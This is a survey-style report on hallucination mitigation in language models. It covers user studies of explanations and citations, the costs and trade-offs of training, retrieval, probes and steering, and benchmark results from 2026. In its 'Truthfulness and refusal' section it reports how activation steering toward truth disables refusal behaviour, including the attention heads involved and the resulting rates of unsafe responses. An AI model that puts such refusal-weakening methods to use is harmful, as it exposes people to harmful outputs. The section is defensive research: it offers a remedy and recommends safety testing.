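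*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Some of the other claims had support elsewhere in the answer's citations, and 14–53% had support only in pages that the search had found but the answer didn't cite. At least 15–20% had no support in any page found, and these claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy. Invented links were rare, at 1–2% of citations. More often, the cited page was real but didn't support the claim next to it, which users can find out only by reading the page.

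### What people do with explanations

Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw responses from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The table's last column averages the results for right and wrong responses.

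| The response included | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Showing sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers partly because the study used questions that most people get wrong.

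The best choice depends on how accurate the assistant is. If these acceptance rates stayed the same, adding an explanation to the sources would raise people's overall accuracy if the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. But most of that gain would come from people agreeing with the assistant more often, and they would catch fewer of its errors.

Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the assistant wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the assistant's answer was wrong, people were right 30.3% of the time if the explanation was contradictory and 16.7% if it was consistent, so most were misled either way. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, which is a very small sample.

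Most people (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. The pages in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so links that don't support their claims would probably help less.

People check more when evidence is easy to reach and checking is their task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim and only three people opened none.

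Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of evidence in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The rates in the last column follow from the published averages.

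| Evidence | Seconds per judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong details accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 60% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the number of errors people caught differed greatly. People who read the explanations accepted nearly all the correct details and most of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI that had extracted the details more than the other groups did.

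The study's design made the explanations especially misleading. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes pointed out an error anyway. Explanations from a model told to look for mistakes might have worked much better.

### When an explanation does help

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations clearly helped people answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who also saw a model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. With explanations, people accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and found the correct answer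 more often when the AI was wrong (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

The same kind of explanation did not improve accuracy on the visual puzzles. In a separate study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. When a model explains a birthday or a court case, the explanation adds claims that the reader can't check without another source. The contradictory Brazil explanation fits this pattern because the reader could find the error by comparing two numbers. Most hallucinations are more like a wrong birthday than a faulty LSAT argument, so the LSAT result may not apply to them.

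Another approach is to give the reader both sides. Palod and colleagues compared five kinds of response, with 25 people for each. Everyone judged eight solutions, half of them wrong:

| Shown with the solution | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
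| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments for and against, but this was only about seven in 100 fewer than when they were shown no explanation, and the difference could be chance. Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't clearly show this, because the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The results for arguments in favour fit their conclusion better. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports the general worry, because people who agreed with and trusted a model's output more were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning.

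Readers may also make poor use of good information. Among the people solving Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option got 60.5% right. Taking the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would have raised this to 69.5%. The researchers worked out this rule afterwards from the same responses, so it needs testing on new data.

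### The cost of checking

Written reasons and citations add little computation to an answer, apart from the searches. Exact word scores are infeasible to compute for any prompt of ordinary length, and even a rough estimate can take hundreds of runs of the model. The main burden of all three is the reader's time, which cheaper computing doesn't reduce.

People who had three paragraphs took 33 seconds to check each claim. At that speed, checking a long answer with 60 claims would take 33 minutes. With full articles, it would take about 46 minutes. Checking claims against the open web would probably take longer, because Irons and colleagues' participants already had the right article. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on a source spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

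A detector could direct readers to the claims most worth checking, though they would then miss any false claim it didn't flag. A developer could also check the citations before the user sees the answer. Onweller and colleagues' system already does this check automatically by extracting each cited claim, fetching the page and marking whether it supports the claim. Removing or rewriting the unsupported claims would reduce errors, as RARR does, rather than only expose them. It would also lose some true claims, because the system marks a correct claim as unsupported if it is missing from the cited page.

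## How do the methods compare in accuracy, cost and side effects?

The methods are hard to compare because researchers haven't tried them all on the same model with the same questions. Most studies test one method, or a few from the same family, so reviewers have to compare the results of very different experiments.

### What reviews say about the trade-offs

*From Illusion to Insight* (Kazlaris, Antoniou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 300 studies and describes the typical trade-offs of each family of methods. Training is expensive beforehand but adds little to the cost of each answer. Prompting is the cheapest and often works surprisingly well, though its effect depends on the wording and can drift in long conversations. Checking a finished answer gives the most precise results and leaves an audit trail, but it takes extra runs of the model. Inspecting activations doesn't usually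 change the output by itself.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and most of them fit the experiments in earlier sections. The claim that fits less well is Kazlaris and colleagues' view that trained behaviour tends to carry over to new tasks if the training examples express uncertainty. Trust-Align 7B had learned to abstain, yet it attempted fewer than half of the unfamiliar questions it could have answered from the material.

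Self-reflection reportedly helps mainly in models with about 70 billion parameters or more, and can make smaller models express doubt about their correct answers. That may be why Chain-of-Verification worked on a 65-billion-parameter model, while some much smaller models were poor at comparing their own samples.

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, attach percentages to the methods. They reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, and their summary table lists every range below as a reduction in hallucination. Their text describes several of them differently:

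| Method | Range | What the text describes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30–50% | Fewer factual errors on medical questions |
| Self-checking | 20–35% | Better factual accuracy |
| Specialized training | 15–25% | Fewer hallucinations than with standard training |
| Red teaming (trying to provoke errors) | 20–40% | Better detection of hallucinations |
| Human review | 85–95% | Overall accuracy |

These figures don't show that self-checking beats training, because a 25% improvement in accuracy can mean very different reductions in errors. If a model starts with 40 right answers per 100, it ends with 50, and its errors fall by 17%. If it starts with 75, it ends with about 94, and its errors fall by 75%. The figure for human review has a similar problem. A system that goes from 80% to 90% accuracy has cut its errors by 50%, not 90%.

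The range for training is also limited to contrastive learning, which teaches a model to tell factual text from hallucinated text, so it isn't evidence about training on curated answers or rewarding a model for abstaining. None of the ranges includes how many right answers a model stops giving because of a method.

Basu and Huynh did not do a meta-analysis because the 44 studies' designs and outcome measures differed too much, so they don't claim to have measured an average effect. They rated only 11 of the studies as high quality. Seven are themselves reviews, so some experiments may be counted more than once.

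The numbers in Lamba and colleagues' survey can't be used to rank the methods, because its tables show that they come from different kinds of tests. The result for retrieval is a gain of 10 points on a set of search questions, the result for prompt engineering is a detector's score of 0.927, and the result for adversarial training is accuracy on deliberately altered images.

### Comparisons on the same model

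A few of the experiments in earlier sections did compare different families under the same conditions. Altinisik and colleagues tested two kinds of fine-tuning, knowledge probing and VeriFY, against self-consistency, which needs no training. From their TriviaQA results, it is possible to calculate how many wrong answers each method avoided for every right answer it lost:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
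|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Self-consistency | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| VeriFY | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

VeriFY has the best ratio on all three models, although some of these ratios are based on a loss of only two or three right answers per 100. The choice of model matters more than the choice of method. Self-consistency does six times better on Gemma-2-9B than on Llama-3.1-8B with the same questions, which is a larger gap than the one between the best and worst methods on any one model. A percentage pooled from studies of different models can therefore reflect differences between the models more than the effect of the method.

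Siddiqui and colleagues compared a written instruction with a trained soft prompt, and the results also differed between models. On Llama, the instruction avoided more wrong answers in total than the soft prompt did, and nearly four for each right answer it lost. On Gemma, the instruction lost right answers without avoiding any wrong ones.

Retrieval and fine-tuning are harder to substitute for each other. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 7B wrote more accurate biographies with a search system, but fine-tuning it on those biographies made it less accurate than before.

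Kazlaris and colleagues conclude that retrieval reduces hallucination when the search results are precise and current, the model sticks closely to them, and something checks each claim and withholds unsupported ones. If any of these conditions is not met, retrieval can make hallucination worse.

### Do the gains add up?

The percentage reductions in error from two methods can't be added together. Suppose retrieval removes 40% of errors and a checking step removes 30% of those that remain. Together they leave 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the errors, a reduction of 58%, not 70%. The reduction is smaller if both methods tend to catch the same errors, because the checking step then removes less than 30% of what retrieval leaves.

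Basu and Huynh cite a study in which retrieval combined with checks on low-confidence text cut hallucination by 40–60%. If retrieval alone achieves 30–50%, the checks removed only about 14–20% of the remaining errors, less than the range for self-checking would suggest. These figures come from different studies, so they don't establish that the two methods catch some of the same errors. Basu and Huynh also write that combinations consistently did better than single methods, but this claim deserves less weight because they say few studies have compared combinations systematically.

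Combining methods can also reduce false claims by more than their separate effects predict. In Prasad and colleagues' work on probes, training alone reduced false claims by 10%, and running the probes with a model that hadn't had this training reduced them by about 31%. Together they reduced false claims by 58%, compared with about 38% if the two had worked independently. This is probably because training taught the model how to respond when a probe flags a claim, which helps little without the probe.

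Retrieval and rewards for abstaining also seem to complement each other, because retrieval supplies missing facts and the rewards discourage guessing when facts are still missing. Consistent with this, TruthRL increased Llama's correct answers only when the model had retrieved documents.

### What each method costs

The table summarizes the requirements and costs from earlier sections and includes retrieval for comparison. Each dollar or computing figure comes from a single study, so it indicates only the rough scale of the cost.

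| Method | Data needed | Access to the model | One-off cost | Added cost per answer | After a model update | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Test questions | Prompt only | Writing and testing | A few words | Retest | The wording |
| Repeated sampling | Test questions | Prompt only | Choosing a cut-off | Several answers and a comparison | Reset the cut-off | The conflicting answers |
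| Chain-of-Verification | Test questions | Prompt only | Writing and testing | 12 to 22 extra calls for ten claims (separate checks) | Retest | Each check and its answer |
| Retrieval | Documents or a search service | Prompt only | Setting up the search | A search and a longer prompt | Retest | The passages |
| Curated fine-tuning (Recall Rewrite) | Example answers and a stronger model | Weights | $44 in fees for 3,468 examples, plus computing | None | Quiz the new model, rewrite the data, retrain | The record of each deleted claim |
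| RL with credit for abstaining | Questions with known answers | Weights | More than 100 GPU-hours in two studies | None | Retrain | The reward rule |
| Probe | Thousands of labelled claims | Activations | Mostly labelling | Almost none | Refit, perhaps with the same labels | A score for each claim |
| Steering | True and false answers | Activations | Small | Almost none | Find a new direction | The size of the push, and sometimes its meaning |
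| RL rewarded by probes | About 5 million checked claims | Weights | Roughly $60,000 for labels and at least $2,500 for training | Probes, plus corrections to flagged claims | Redo both | The corrections in the text |

People who use a closed commercial model through its ordinary service can use only the first four methods. All of these except a written instruction make every answer noticeably more expensive. The four methods also give readers the most to inspect. Training shifts the cost to the developer and gives readers an ordinary-looking answer.

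Broad labels can also mislead about cost. Lamba and colleagues rate the cost of fine-tuning as "very high", but their example is the development of Llama 2. Fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand examples costs far less.

### When training is cheaper than checking

Whether it is cheaper to train a model or to check its answers depends largely on how many questions it will answer before the developer replaces it. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of training and $c$ the ordinary cost of an answer. If a checking prompt multiplies the tokens per answer by $m$, training becomes cheaper after

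$$N = \frac{F}{(m-1)\,c}$$

answers. Suppose training costs $5,000 including data and testing, an ordinary answer costs half a cent, and checking multiplies the tokens by five. Each check adds two cents, so the break-even point is 250,000 answers. If the developer changes models every six months, the system has to answer about 1,400 questions a day for training to pay off.

The example uses invented prices and assumes that all tokens cost the same, that the fine-tuned model costs no more to run than the original, and that both methods remove the same number of errors and lose the same number of right answers.

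The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a cheap detector sends only one answer in five for checking, the average added cost falls to 0.4 cents and the break-even point rises to 1.25 million answers. If every answer is checked, but the fine-tuned model declines three more answerable questions per 100 than the checking prompt does, and each one costs 50 cents because an employee has to deal with it, the extra 1.5 cents per answer uses up most of the saving and moves the break-even point to a million answers. With four more declined questions per 100, training never pays off. Differences of this size between methods are common in the experiments above, so a developer who compares only token prices could easily choose the wrong method.

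### Truthfulness and refusal

A method that reduces hallucination can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward the truth, Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX. TruthX learns a direction for truth with an autoencoder. Both methods raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA but made the model comply with more harmful requests.

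In a simpler follow-up test, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a minimal LoRA adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. This gave them a single direction for hallucination, and they pushed the model's activations the opposite way. A classifier judged whether the model's responses to harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject were unsafe.

| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongReject |
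|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A mild push is fairly safe but barely improves accuracy. Pushes that raise accuracy by more than a point or two also disable much of the model's refusal behaviour. A random push of the same size would be a useful control here too.

To look for a cause, they switched off attention heads one at a time. For each head, they calculated

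$$C = \big[\log P(\text{wrong}) - \log P'(\text{wrong})\big] - \big[\log P(\text{right}) - \log P'(\text{right})\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability of an answer in the intact model and $P'$ its probability without that head. A positive $C$ means that the head favours the wrong answer. They repeated the test with refusals and harmful responses in place of the wrong and right answers, and found that some of the heads that favoured wrong answers also favoured refusals. Steering toward the truth weakened these heads, and refusals with them.

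They also disabled the 20 heads with the most overlap, and the model gave many more unsafe responses. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen those heads partly for supporting refusal. Disabling them was always likely to reduce refusals.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses factual knowledge along with harmful content, but their own example indicates that a model that answers more questions may not answer them truthfully. The ordinary model refuses a question about race and crime that contains a slur, while the "truthful" response gives crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model made them up.

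Their remedy applies to fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder to separate the features for refusal from those for hallucination in the shared heads, then remove from every training step the part that would alter the refusal features:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi(g)$$

Here $g$ is the change that training would normally make, and $\Pi(g)$ is the part of it that lies along the refusal features. They tried this while fine-tuning the Llama model on commonsense questions:

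| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 59.2% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LoRA | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The advantage was much larger when a tenth of the training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. After LoRA training on this data, the model gave unsafe responses to 55% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 4% when training could not change the refusal features.

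Part of the advantage may come from extra data, since the protected version used 200 harmful prompts that the standard and LoRA versions did not. The remedy also raised one TruthfulQA score only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on ordinary fine-tuning, not on the steering that caused the problem. Their results show that a developer can fine-tune a model without weakening its refusals, but not that strong steering toward the truth is safe. It therefore makes sense to test a model on harmful requests as well as factual questions after applying any of these methods.

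### Deployed models in late 2026

Most of the controlled experiments used small open models. For the leading commercial models, the best public evidence comes from benchmarks, which compare finished products instead of methods.

Scores on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult questions by Jackson and colleagues, have risen sharply. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the best models scored slightly above zero on right answers minus wrong ones. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67, even though this version is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

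Most of that score comes from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, while the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed earlier in 2026, on the easier set, was 57%. Its score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. It abstains on the rest.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the same test, at 4% of the questions they don't get right. A model with that rate and 50% accuracy would answer only two questions in 100 wrongly, but it would score 48, well below Claude Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, so a model evidently doesn't need much knowledge to guess rarely. Which of these models is best depends on whether the user can tolerate a wrong answer more easily than no answer.

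Long answers with citations are harder. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, followed by two further questions in the same conversation. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. The figures are hallucination rates in percent, from models that their makers have since replaced:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
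|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 46.4 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 79.4 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 72.7 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 36.8 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 58.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

A claim counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong or if the cited source doesn't support it. True claims with bad citations are therefore included, so these rates don't mean that most of the claims were false. In programming, Fan and colleagues instead marked a whole response as hallucinated if it contained any invented package or function, so the average mixes two measures.

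Web search helped more than reasoning did, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 on law and didn't improve Claude's results on programming. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source didn't support was still 51.6%, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

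Switching to a newer model can reduce hallucination as much as adding a new method. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 lowered the average hallucination rate by 13 percentage points. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.2 lowered it by 5 points, and then adding search lowered it by nearly 16. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Increasing the reasoning effort didn't consistently lower the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high.

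Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models usually declined to answer about the invented items but guessed about the obscure ones. Tests that use only invented names may therefore make models look more cautious than they are with real but little-known subjects.

Checking such answers by hand takes a lot of work. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers, or about five minutes per claim. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the automatic judge's verdicts matched theirs 87.9% of the time.

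Laboratories' own figures can differ widely from results on other tests. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 family, without web search, had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%, or 64.8% with reasoning. Both results can be right because the tests differ in subject, difficulty and what counts as a hallucination. A Google model tops Google's own factuality benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

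Laboratories seldom disclose which method produced a gain. A new model may differ from the last one in size, pretraining data, post-training and tools all at once. Even when developers name a method, as the Fanar team did with self-verification traces, its effect is hard to separate from that of their other changes. Claude Fable 5.2's score is good evidence that the model knows a great deal, but another developer can't use the score to decide whether to spend money on curated data, rewards for abstaining or probes.
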